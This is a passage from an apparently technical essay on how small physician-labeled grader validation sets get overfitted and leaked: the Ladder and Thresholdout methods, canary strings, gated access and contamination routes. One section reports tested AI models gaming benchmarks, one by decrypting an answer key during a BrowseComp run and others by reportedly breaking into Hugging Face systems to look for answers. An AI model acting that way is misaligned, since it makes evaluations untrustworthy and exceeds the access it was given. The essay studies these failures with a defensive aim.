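Developers usually write each new prompt in response to earlier scores rather than working from a fixed list. If prompt 12 beats prompt 11, the developer extends prompt 12 to make prompt 13. Had a few labels been different, prompt 11 might have won, and prompt 13 would have been different too. The bound therefore has to add up the risk over every prompt the developer might have written after every possible sequence of scores. Agreement on 200 items can take 201 values, so 50 exact scores could lead to as many as 201⁵⁰ different final prompts. With that number, the formula gives a margin of 82 points, which is too wide to be useful.

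That is a worst case, and most developers will never come near it. But Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that does far more damage than trying versions from a fixed list. Applied to a set of accept-or-reject labels, it works like this:

1. Submit k lists of random verdicts, one verdict per item, and record their scores.
2. Keep the lists that matched at least half the labels.
3. For each item, take the majority verdict among the lists kept.
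4. Submit the result.

Each list kept in step 2 matches the labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these slight advantages into a larger one. If half the labels are "accept", the final list has an accuracy of 50% on new items, but it would score about 61% against 200 labels after 50 submissions and about 71% after 200 submissions. The error grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas for a fixed list it grows only as √(log k / n).

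Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the public score. They compared their own scoring method with that of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions and reports scores to five decimal places. The attack strongly biased the Kaggle-style score, but the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

An automated optimizer can do something similar to submitting random verdicts, though no one building a medical grader would intend it. This can happen if the optimizer tries many small prompt edits, keeps those that raised the score and merges them into one prompt.

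### The Ladder

The attack works because every submission returns a precise score. In the mechanism that Blum and Hardt propose, called the Ladder, a submission earns a new score only if it clearly beats the best one so far:

1. Choose a step size, such as 3 points, and keep a posted best score.
2. When a developer submits a version, compute its agreement privately.
3. If it beats the posted best by more than the step, post the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
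4. Otherwise, show the old posted score again, whether the new version was slightly better or much worse.

Developers then learn from most submissions only that the score was not high enough to be posted. The posted score can rise only a limited number of times before it reaches 100%, so the bound has to cover far fewer possible sequences of posted scores.

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the current best item by item and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a team can apply this rule by hand. The team counts the items that only the new grader gets right and the items that only the old one gets right. The new score replaces the old one if the first count exceeds the second by more than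 the square root of their sum. If the new grader fixes 13 items and breaks 7, the difference is 6 and the square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the new score replaces the old one. If it fixes 12 and breaks 8, the difference is 4 and the old score stays. The test is lenient, since a new grader that is only as good as the old one would pass a single comparison by chance about 15% of the time.

When the attack was adapted to the Ladder, the error in the Ladder's score stayed within what would be expected from picking the luckiest of k random submissions. The Ladder therefore removes most of the extra error caused by adaptive reuse, but the error from picking the highest score remains. In the example of 50 equally good prompts with unrelated errors, the final posted score would be roughly 85%, compared with 86.4% without the Ladder.

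The Ladder mechanism does little harm to honest users. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 3,600 public test items, and the ranking barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the test shows that the mechanism was harmless there but does not show that it was needed.

The mathematical guarantee is useless for small sets. For 50 adaptive submissions on 200 labels, even with the best choice of step, the theorem guarantees only that the posted score is within about 56 points of the truth. A guarantee of 10 points would take about 32,000 labels. Hardt (2017) later found another attack that badly biases the original Ladder, described in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. Adding random noise to the comparisons and posted scores defeats that attack and improves the theoretical error from roughly n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5),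 but the added noise is a drawback for a team whose scores are already too noisy.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues approach the problem by comparing two sets of labels. Their method, Thresholdout, lets developers study a training set freely and uses the holdout set mainly to warn them when they have overfitted. For a grader, the tuning part would serve as the training set:

1. Compute the new version's agreement on the tuning part and on the holdout set.
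2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the method adds a little random noise, return the tuning score. The developer learns only that the scores were close.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The noise limits how much any single label can influence the replies. Dwork and colleagues borrowed this idea from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. A developer whose versions don't overfit can ask a very large number of questions, because only overfitted versions use up the budget.

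They tested the method on 20,000 synthetic items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. Half of the items formed the holdout set. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the ordinary holdout set. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When the researchers gave 20 attributes a real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

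This experiment is more worrying than the leaderboard attack because the analyst behaves like a normal, careful researcher. The error came from using the same held-out data to check each attribute and then to test the combination.

Thresholdout is not practical with a few hundred labels. The constants in the proof require about 1.3 million holdout items to answer 50 questions to within 10 points, even with a budget of one overfitted version. Dwork and colleagues say that those settings are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones, including a threshold of 4 points. The looser settings wouldn't work for the team either. With 40 tuning labels and 80 selection labels, a prompt overfitted to neither part would still have scores on the two parts that differ by more than 4 points about 60% of the time, so false alarms would use up most of the budget.

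The Ladder's rule still seems worth adopting because it requires no extra labels and stops developers from reacting to differences of two or three items. The team should treat the rule only as a sensible habit, though, and take its reported number from the locked part.

### How grader developers use their labels

Grader developers do consult small sets many times. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web documents with short moral reflections inserted, and built a grader to judge the reflections' quality. Six of the co-authors wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections. An AI agent, working closely with the researchers, then revised the grader's prompt about 50 times to match the reviews. Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with about 80% agreement on whether to accept a reflection.

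The same prompt's kappa could vary by about 0.13 from one run to the next. With that much variation, the best of 50 readings would look noticeably better than the first even if none of the revisions had improved the grader. The small number of reflections adds a standard error of about 0.1. Minder and colleagues took sensible precautions: they tested one change at a time, ignored small movements in kappa, tried revisions on additional items, and rejected edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason. They also kept a quarter of the documents out of the calibration, but that is only about 20 reflections, which gives kappa a standard error of about 0.2.

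Some of the improvement is probably real, since the agent learned from detailed reviews and not just from scores. But 0.55 isn't a held-out result. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews were not a fixed benchmark, because the team was still adding to them as the guidelines changed, and they call the kappa figures illustrative. The team then used the grader to help choose which model would write 51 million reflections. It accepted 95.4% of the winner's sample and 93.4% of the runner-up's, but this gap means little when the grader disagrees with reviewers a fifth of the time. The winner was also slightly cheaper to run, so the choice was reasonable either way.

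*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) used its human labels once. The benchmark tests whether a model notices needs that a user has implied but not stated. The grader had already scored the answers when the researchers sampled 60 of them for people to rate, so the ratings could not have shaped its scores. Before the analysis, the researchers registered three main statistics and a rule for excluding unreliable raters. On the 45 items with at least three ratings, the grader matched the majority 64% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.59 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.79).

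That interval is wide, but nobody had picked the result from 50 attempts. However, the exclusion rule removed raters whose kappa against the grader was below 0.10, and dropping people for disagreeing with the grader tends to raise the grader's measured agreement. The rule removed only one rater, so the effect is probably small. A rule based on how well raters agree with one another would have avoided the problem.

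### Evidence that reuse does little harm

The best evidence against worrying about reuse comes from Kaggle. Most Kaggle competitions split the test set in two. Entrants can see their scores on the public part as often as the rules allow, and scores on the private part decide the winner. If entrants were overfitting to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little or no sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where one would expect the most overfitting, the effect was usually below 1 percentage point. The researchers question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable.

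An earlier replication, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, provides similar evidence. Researchers had tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for years, and Recht and colleagues built new test sets to see whether the reported progress was real. According to Roelofs and colleagues, the old benchmarks still supported genuine progress and showed surprisingly little adaptive overfitting. They caution that the new images may have differed from the old ones in other ways, which makes it hard to separate the causes of any drop in accuracy, and that most of the classifiers belonged to one family of models.

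These results are reassuring for large test sets but are much weaker evidence about small ones. Among the competitions scored by accuracy in the Kaggle study, the one with the most submissions had about 35,000, scored on 249,344 public test items. The standard error at 80% accuracy is then 0.08 points, so even the best of 35,000 equally good and unrelated submissions would score only about a third of a point above its true accuracy. A study of that competition could hardly have found a large effect. For the team with 200 labels, the standard error is 35 times larger.

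Another competition, a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, is more informative. At 80% accuracy, unrelated errors among submissions could have inflated the top public score by nearly 3 points. Instead, the top tenth of submissions generally did slightly better on the private part. This suggests that real submissions are similar enough to reduce the role of luck in picking a winner, and the same should hold for similar prompts. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation for why reuse often does little harm. If people use the holdout set only to check whether a new version is well above the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

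Roelofs and colleagues have little evidence from small sets. Five of their 34 competitions scored by accuracy had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One had a flawed split, three had a public or private part of 90, 100 or 209 items, and the fifth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The researchers don't count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because small sets are noisy and partly because the gap narrowed among the best submissions. That seems fair, but it means the study can't separate overfitting from chance in the sets closest in size to an expert calibration set. The researchers tentatively recommend at least 10,000 test examples, far more than most expert panels can label.

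Overfitting is also easier in grader development than in a competition. Kaggle entrants see only scores, while a developer who reads a grader's disagreements with the physicians sees the items and labels. An automated optimizer can try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, and it always keeps the highest-scoring one, even when a person would find the gain implausible. There is little direct evidence on how much this inflates agreement. The DeepSeek grader's drop in kappa, described in the previous section, is consistent with inflation, but it came from a single grader. It seems reasonable to expect a long search on 200 items to inflate agreement by a few points, and to worry much less about a set of 10,000.

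### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where choosing among versions seems to have mattered. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. The organizers let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release.

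To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The intervals were about 20 points on each side, so a gap of this size is ordinary noise, but a company that tests privately could publish only the better score and gain four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may have reflected a real difference in quality.

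The benefit of testing many versions is less certain. The main text reports that 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points in a simulation, but a summary box gives about 100 points for 10 versions. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, although the experiment with identical copies is simple enough to be credible despite that conflict of interest.

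This evidence is compatible with the Kaggle results because Kaggle decides its winners on a private part of the test data that gave no feedback, which removes the advantage of having picked a lucky version. On Chatbot Arena, companies could choose which noisy score to publish. Many teams that validate graders can do the same, since they run the tests themselves and nobody else sees the failed versions. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena's organizers publish every score permanently and cap how many versions a company can test privately at once, for example at three.

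### A consultation budget

A team can apply the same ideas to its own labels by deciding, before development starts, how much information the set may reveal. Dwork and colleagues prove that the bound depends on how many different sequences of replies developers could have received. If only 32 sequences are possible, developers can end up with at most 32 different final graders, so the bound for 32 fixed versions applies even though they used every reply to choose their next step. The table shows the 95% margins for 200 items.

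| What the developers learn | Possible final versions | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One score for one finished version | 1 | 9.6 points |
| Scores for 50 versions fixed in advance | 50 | 13.8 points |
| 5 yes-or-no replies | 32 | 13.4 points |
| 10 yes-or-no replies | 1,024 | 16.3 points |
| 50 yes-or-no replies, stopping after the third "yes" | 20,876 | 18.5 points |
| 50 yes-or-no replies with no limit | 2⁵⁰ | 31.0 points |
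| 50 exact scores | 201⁵⁰ | 82 points |

These margins hold even for the worst possible developer, and typical errors will be much smaller. They also assume that developers learn nothing else about the items. Comparing the margins is still useful for planning. Five yes-or-no replies widen the margin about as much as testing 50 prompts from a fixed list, so a team with many ideas should write them all down first and test them together.

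For the 80-item selection part, a reasonable limit might be one comparison of a fixed list of graders, followed by at most five yes-or-no questions about whether a later revision beats the current grader by the Ladder's rule. Someone who is not building the grader should hold the labels, run the tests and send back only the answer. Developers should have no way to run the tests themselves, and an automated optimizer should have access only to the tuning part, because it could use up all the allowed queries in minutes. The locked part should be used only once.

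Routine checks for a broken grader need a separate allowance. A team may want to recheck its grader against the labels whenever the provider updates the underlying model. Reporting an exact score each time would leak a lot, but an alarm that sounds only when agreement falls below, say, 70% leaks very little. If the team commits to stop using the set for these checks after the first alarm, 50 checks have only 51 possible outcomes, and the margin is the same 13.8 points as for 50 fixed versions.

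The person who holds the labels should log each consultation: the date, who asked, the exact prompt, model and threshold, the reason for the test, the private score and the reply. The log should include versions that the team later abandoned, since a reader can't judge the best score without knowing how many versions were tested. The team should publish the number of consultations alongside the grader's agreement. If the team uses up its allowed consultations before the grader is good enough, it can move the selection items into the tuning part, where developers may read them freely, and ask the physicians to label new ones.

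## Deciding who may read the set and in what form

A cap on consultations limits only people who must request scores. Anyone who can open the files can compute scores privately as often as they like, and a web crawler can copy the files into training data before anyone notices. The team with 200 physician-labeled items therefore has to decide who may read the prompts, answers, rubrics and labels, and in what form.

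Keeping the set secret prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels or unfair rubrics in it. The table lists the usual access options from most to least open.

| Form of access | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files on the web | Nothing | Crawlers, copies, web search during a test | None |
| Plain files with a canary string | Training by developers who filter for the string | Developers who don't filter; copies without the string | None |
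| Encrypted files with a published password | Automatic crawlers | Any person or AI agent that uses the password; decrypted copies | Almost none |
| Gated downloads | Crawlers and anonymous readers | Approved readers who copy or train on the files | Critics need the custodian's approval |
| Public prompts, withheld labels | Copying of the official labels | Training on the prompts; developers who label them independently | Nobody outside can check the labels |
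| Hosted evaluation that returns only scores | Copying of prompts and labels | Fitting to the scores; models that run on someone else's computers | Outsiders must trust the items and the scoring |
| Fully private set | All outside readers | Insiders; published source material | Outsiders see only the reported result |

Much of the advice about these options comes from Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*. They make the strict assumption that any crawler or company that could have trained on the data did. They also assume that developers are honest and prefer clean test data, so their measures guard more against accidents than cheating.

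### Canary strings

When the files are public, anyone can rerun the team's grader, dispute a label or spot a mistake that the original panel missed. A canary string is an attempt to keep those benefits while keeping the data out of training. It works like this:

1. The dataset's authors generate a long random string, put it in every file, and ask anyone who quotes the data to include it.
2. AI developers search their training documents for the string and discard the documents that contain it.
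3. Later, anyone can ask a finished model to recite the string. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model without web access that recites it must have met it in training.

The practice of putting canary strings in benchmarks began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many later benchmarks adopted longer strings that contain the BIG-bench one, so a developer who filters training data for the original string also removes those benchmarks.

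The second step is voluntary, and it often seems to fail. The post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string. The reason is known for Google, which chooses to remove documents containing the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering for canary strings. The post's author thinks this is weaker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the string, but would prefer to use both methods.

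Text matching and canary strings each catch pages that the other misses. Text matching misses a page that discusses a benchmark in detail without quoting a question. More importantly for a small team, a company can't search for questions it has never seen. If the 200 medical items leaked onto an obscure website, a company could remove them by their canary string without knowing that the set existed.

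Anthropic's case is harder to explain. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's training and testing, Anthropic says that it dropped documents containing the BIG-bench string or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center. The model can apparently recite the BIG-bench string anyway. One innocent explanation is that some pages print the string with a stray space or line break, so an exact search would miss it but the model would still learn it. Anthropic does report that unusual formatting let some evaluation documents through its other filters. Whatever the cause, the recitation proves only that the string got into training, not that the test items did.

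Anthropic also asks people to attach canary strings to the model responses that an evaluation produces. In grader checks, much of the valuable material is in the results file, which holds graded answers and sometimes the physicians' comments on them, so marking only the question file leaves that material unmarked.

A canary string can also help detect a leak from a private set. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate between people, publishes its string in a public code repository and attaches the same string to every unpublished item. According to the paper, if a model's developers never had access to the repository, a model that recites the string must have learned it from the unpublished items. But anyone can read a public repository, and it's hard to see how the maintainers could show that a company's crawler never did.

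Using two different strings would avoid this problem. The public BIG-bench string would let developers filter out a stray copy, and a secret string, placed only in the private files, would identify the source if a model ever reproduced it. The team could also give each outside partner a copy with its own secret string, which would show whose copy had leaked. Secret strings would still miss many leaks, since a model may not memorize a string that appears only a few times in its training data.

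### Encryption and gated downloads

Jacovi and colleagues recommend putting test data in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. This keeps the data from crawlers, which collect text automatically and don't enter passwords, but not from a person who wants to take it. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawling systems unpack compressed files. *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers* offers software for the same purpose. It packs a dataset into a single file that its makers describe as safer than a standard zip file.

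Encryption stops protecting the set once someone decrypts the data and posts it elsewhere. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a license that forbids distributing altered versions, which would cover a decrypted copy. They also ask dataset websites not to display test items in their online viewers. Sample items printed with their labels in a paper are also exposed in plain text, so the team should choose them from its tuning part.

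A gated download requires a login, and sometimes a form or an approval, which should stop a well-behaved crawler. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Anthropic's crawler doesn't go behind passwords or CAPTCHAs. But crawling is only one source of training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also came from third parties, data-labeling services and paid contractors. A gate doesn't stop an approved reader from passing a copy to one of them.

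Gating access gives the custodian a record of who downloaded the set and when, which is useful if the items later turn up somewhere. It also lets the custodian turn away critics. A team that wants others to trust its results should publish its approval rules and the number of requests it refused.

### Withheld labels and hosted evaluation

The team could publish its 200 prompts and answers but keep the physicians' verdicts private. Outside developers would run their graders, submit 200 verdicts each and receive an agreement score. Developers could not copy the labels directly, but they could still fit a grader to them through repeated submissions, so the service needs the query limits described earlier.

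Withholding labels gives only partial protection. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a developer who finds the prompts on the web and pays its own experts to answer them can end up with training data very close to the withheld labels, perhaps without knowing that the prompts came from a test.

People also avoid services that keep the answers hidden. Jacovi and colleagues picked five datasets with hidden-answer leaderboards at random and found that, for an average of 4.2 models per dataset, developers had cited the data without submitting results, relying on the public development items instead. Five datasets is a tiny sample, but the finding is plausible because submitting takes effort. Hosts also have reason to give up, since the service costs money for as long as it runs. If physicians have to judge new answers from every submitted policy model, the host alone may have to pay them.

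In hosted evaluation, the custodian also keeps the prompts and runs the outsider's model itself. This protects the items well if the model's weights are available, because the whole test can run on the custodian's computers. But many leading models are available only through their companies' interfaces, so the custodian has to send every prompt to the company it is testing. That company has a strong interest in the items, although they stay private from everyone else.

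### Fully private sets

If a set is fully private, outsiders can inspect only a description of it and a number. The team can allow some scrutiny by publishing the 40 items in its tuning part. It chose those items at random, so their faults should resemble those of the locked items. If outside physicians disputed 4 of the 40 labels, the team could estimate that about 10% of the locked labels are disputable too, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 24%. That estimate is imprecise, but much better than asking readers to take the labels on trust. The team could also invite a few outside physicians to review the locked part under an agreement not to copy it.

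Keeping the items private doesn't keep all information about their answers away from a model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes by which such information can inflate a score:

- **The item itself.** A model trains on the question and its answer, in the original words or a paraphrase.
- **The source.** A physician writes a question from a published case report, and the report is in the training data.
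- **A later event.** A question asks for a prediction, but the model's training data already contains the outcome.
- **The pattern.** The question is new, but the model has practiced so many of the same form that it no longer needs the intended reasoning.
- **The test run.** The model finds the answer while taking the test, through a web search or a file left in its working environment.

A private set closes only the first route. Of the remaining routes, the second is probably the most common for expert sets, because experts often base items on published cases. A grader may have been exposed to a set's subject and still be independent of its items, but exposure to the exact patient and diagnosis behind an item goes well beyond that.

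Jacovi and colleagues advise against using material that appears on the internet with its solution. When items do come from the web, they recommend publishing the surrounding page with the data, so that others can check whether it reveals the answer. A team can't publish the sources of a private set without exposing its items, but it can record each item's source and report agreement separately for items that physicians wrote from scratch. If the grader does much better on items from published cases, the team should rely on the figure for the physician-written items.

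### Prompts sent to commercial models

Every test of a model through a commercial interface gives the test items to another company. Jacovi and colleagues argue that the first such test compromises the data for all of the company's later models, unless the company guarantees not to train on it. When they wrote in 2023, OpenAI offered that guarantee for some uses of its API but not for text typed into ChatGPT.

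*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Balloccu and colleagues (2024), which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Balloccu and colleagues counted data that researchers had sent to the models under terms that permitted training. The figure is therefore the amount OpenAI could have trained on, and outsiders don't know how much of it the company used.

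At least some companies now have stricter terms, but exceptions remain. Anthropic says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include material from user feedback and bug reports, as well as data that users have explicitly permitted for training. A developer who corrects a wrong verdict through a feedback button or a bug report could therefore give Anthropic the question, the answer and the physicians' label together.

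A promise not to train on prompts also doesn't limit how long the company stores them or which employees can read them. Terms vary by company and account type, so the team should keep a copy of the terms in force on the day of each test.

The team can also send less data to an outside grader. A grader needs the question, the answer and the rubric, but not the physicians' verdict, so the team can compare the grader's output with the labels on its own computers. Labeled examples in the grader's prompt are the exception, and they should come only from the tuning part. Running an open-weight grader locally avoids sending any data out, though that grader may be less accurate. Where a company gives no guarantee, Jacovi and colleagues suggest a rougher test on inexpensive items that the team is willing to discard after one use, such as synthetic variants.

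### Models that find the answers during a test

If a policy model or grader can search the web, it may find a published set and its labels during a test. Han and colleagues (2025) named this search-time contamination. Angulo and colleagues explain that removing the set from the training data doesn't prevent it, nor does choosing a model finished before the set came out.

Encryption with a published password doesn't reliably prevent it either. BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests how well AI agents find information on the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that during a BrowseComp test, Anthropic's model recognized which benchmark it was taking, decrypted the answer key and obtained correct answers from it. Jacovi and colleagues designed their measure for crawlers, which collect text without trying to solve anything. An agent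 that is looking for an answer and can run code is much harder to keep out.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for benchmark answers. Angulo and colleagues note that later accounts dispute what the models were looking for.

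If a grader only has to compare an answer with a rubric, the simplest protection is to turn off its web access. If the task requires searching, the team can supply a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp that Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4.5, limits searches to about 100,000 human-verified documents. Someone should also check the logs for visits to dataset websites and for answers that appear without any work leading to them. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction not to look for the answers as a control, because it works only if the system being tested obeys it.

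Whoever runs a test has to record these precautions, since the people who built the set can't know what a particular model did with its web access, but few do. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review model reports and benchmark papers. In 21 of these documents, the model being tested could have obtained answers from outside its own weights, and only one document fully described the controls against this. The coders gave the same code on this question only 55% of the time, and often disagreed about whether it applied at all. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the reporting would still look poor unless much of the coding was wrong.

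### How publication weakens later grader checks

OpenAI published HealthBench with physicians' verdicts on whether answers met its criteria, so anyone building a medical grader can test it against those verdicts for free. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that they used to grade their own medical models. The test covered 29,511 judgments on 3,671 conversations, and each judgment had verdicts from two to five physicians.

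Their measure was macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent for "not met", so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Gemma scored 0.698 (95% interval 0.692 to 0.705). The physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another in the same way.

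On these figures, the grader matches a typical physician slightly better than another physician would. But the labels had been public since 2025, Gemma 4 came out in 2026, and Google released the model without its training data, so an outsider can't tell whether Gemma had trained on the labels. There is no particular reason to think that it had, and the result could be genuine. Still, the margin over the physicians is only 0.026, which a modest leak could produce. Memorizing about 8% of the judgments would be enough to raise a grader's score from 0.672 to 0.698 if it scored perfectly on those it had memorized. The real share would have to be larger, since no grader can match several physicians who disagree with each other.

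Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also compared Gemma's preferences with those of clinicians on 576 pairs of answers from MOOVE. The platform is open only to clinicians, so a web crawler is less likely to have collected these labels. Gemma agreed with the clinicians 76.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.583. But the pairs are probably easier than average, because the researchers kept only those on which all the clinicians agreed. Choosing between two answers is also a different task from applying a rubric. The MOOVE result therefore supports using Gemma as a grader but does not confirm the 0.698.

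Publishing the HealthBench labels was still worthwhile, because without them the researchers might have had no rubric-based check at all. But the labels become weaker evidence with each new generation of graders, and developers may also deliberately train on them, as discussed in the next section. A team that relies on a public check should add a private one, even if it is small, by having its own physicians label new answers against similar criteria.

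### Custodians with a stake in the result

Whoever holds a private set may have reasons to prefer one result over another. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models on private tests. Its main example is Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI and Cohere. Such a company could favor a client by choosing topics that suit the client's model, or do so unintentionally if the experts who wrote the client's training data then judge that model's answers.

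The article simulates the unintentional case, in which no test items leak and no one tries to cheat. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the experts at two rival companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set of answers. Both experts then chose between the two trained models' responses to 805 new prompts. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 39.1% when Claude judged.

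The 11.6-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the experiment can't show which judge was closer to the truth, since the model trained on Claude's answers may have been better. Physicians may also have less consistent habits than language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human experts. The mechanism is the preference leakage described earlier. The article suggests that evaluators publish their financial ties and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as banks separate divisions with conflicting interests. The team with 200 items can more simply ask its physicians who else they label for. Nobody who writes training answers for a policy model should also label the set that tests it.

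A conflict of interest can arise even at a research organization that sells no training data, as it did with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI built the benchmark with funding from OpenAI but disclosed this only in December 2024, around when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have been more open. It acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI withheld the solutions to about 50 of the 300 problems so that it could check OpenAI's results independently.

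A company that promises not to train on the set can still use scores on it to choose between versions of its model, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath.

The holdout was a good idea, but with only 50 problems it can detect only a large discrepancy. At a score of 25%, the standard error is 6.1 points on 50 problems and 2.7 points on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. A holdout of 100 problems would lower that to about 10 points. A custodian should work out how large an advantage the holdout needs to detect before giving a sponsor access, and should disclose that access along with the first score.

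### Whether private benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues offer seemingly strong evidence against keeping sets private. They studied 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding test data doesn't prevent it.

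Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Across the whole sample, 29 benchmarks, or about half, were highly saturated. If two of the four private benchmarks were highly saturated, the 95% interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. The data are therefore compatible with private benchmarks saturating much more slowly or much faster than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues also found no reliable effect of privacy in a statistical model that accounted for age, size and other properties, but four private benchmarks are too few for any model to estimate that effect well.

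Their measure of saturation also needs some care. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

S is 1 when the five models tie and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. Treating the 500 problems as about 22 gives S = 0.92, which they class as very high saturation. The ordinary standard error would give 0.14, which they class as low. When they tried the ordinary formula on all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class, though the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The claim that nearly half are highly saturated therefore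 depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated, while comparisons between groups depend on it less.

Even a better count would be weak evidence of leakage, because scores can converge without it. Models may have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues count as a good outcome. The set may also be too small to show real differences between models, and Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in larger sets. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to avoid contamination, has a saturation score of 0.99 even though the top models score only about 79%.

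Leakage can also make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five policy models each give acceptable answers to 60% of the team's 200 questions. They tie, so S is 1. If one of them then trains on 50 of the questions with their reference answers, its score rises to 70%, as in the earlier example, and S falls to 0.73. The benchmark now appears to separate the models better, but it only separates the contaminated model from the other four. If all five trained on the same 50 questions, S would return to 1. A team therefore can't use how closely the scores cluster to tell whether its set has leaked.

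## Keeping the items out of training data

Developers sometimes train on expert-labeled sets that other people still use as tests. Some do this openly. Others don't notice the items because they are inside a dataset with no visible connection to the test. A filter can find many of these copies before training starts, but whoever runs it needs the test items, which is a problem if the set is secret.

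### Training on HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench as a test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it as roughly 5,000 conversations for which hundreds of physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. Those criteria are also convenient for reinforcement learning, because a developer can use them to train a model on open-ended medical questions without hiring physicians.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained on 4,000 of the conversations, chosen at random, and tested on the other 1,000. They sorted the criteria into five groups, such as accuracy and completeness, and rewarded one group at a time instead of adding up all the points. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) kept HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's subset of difficult conversations, for the final test and used the rest for training and validation.

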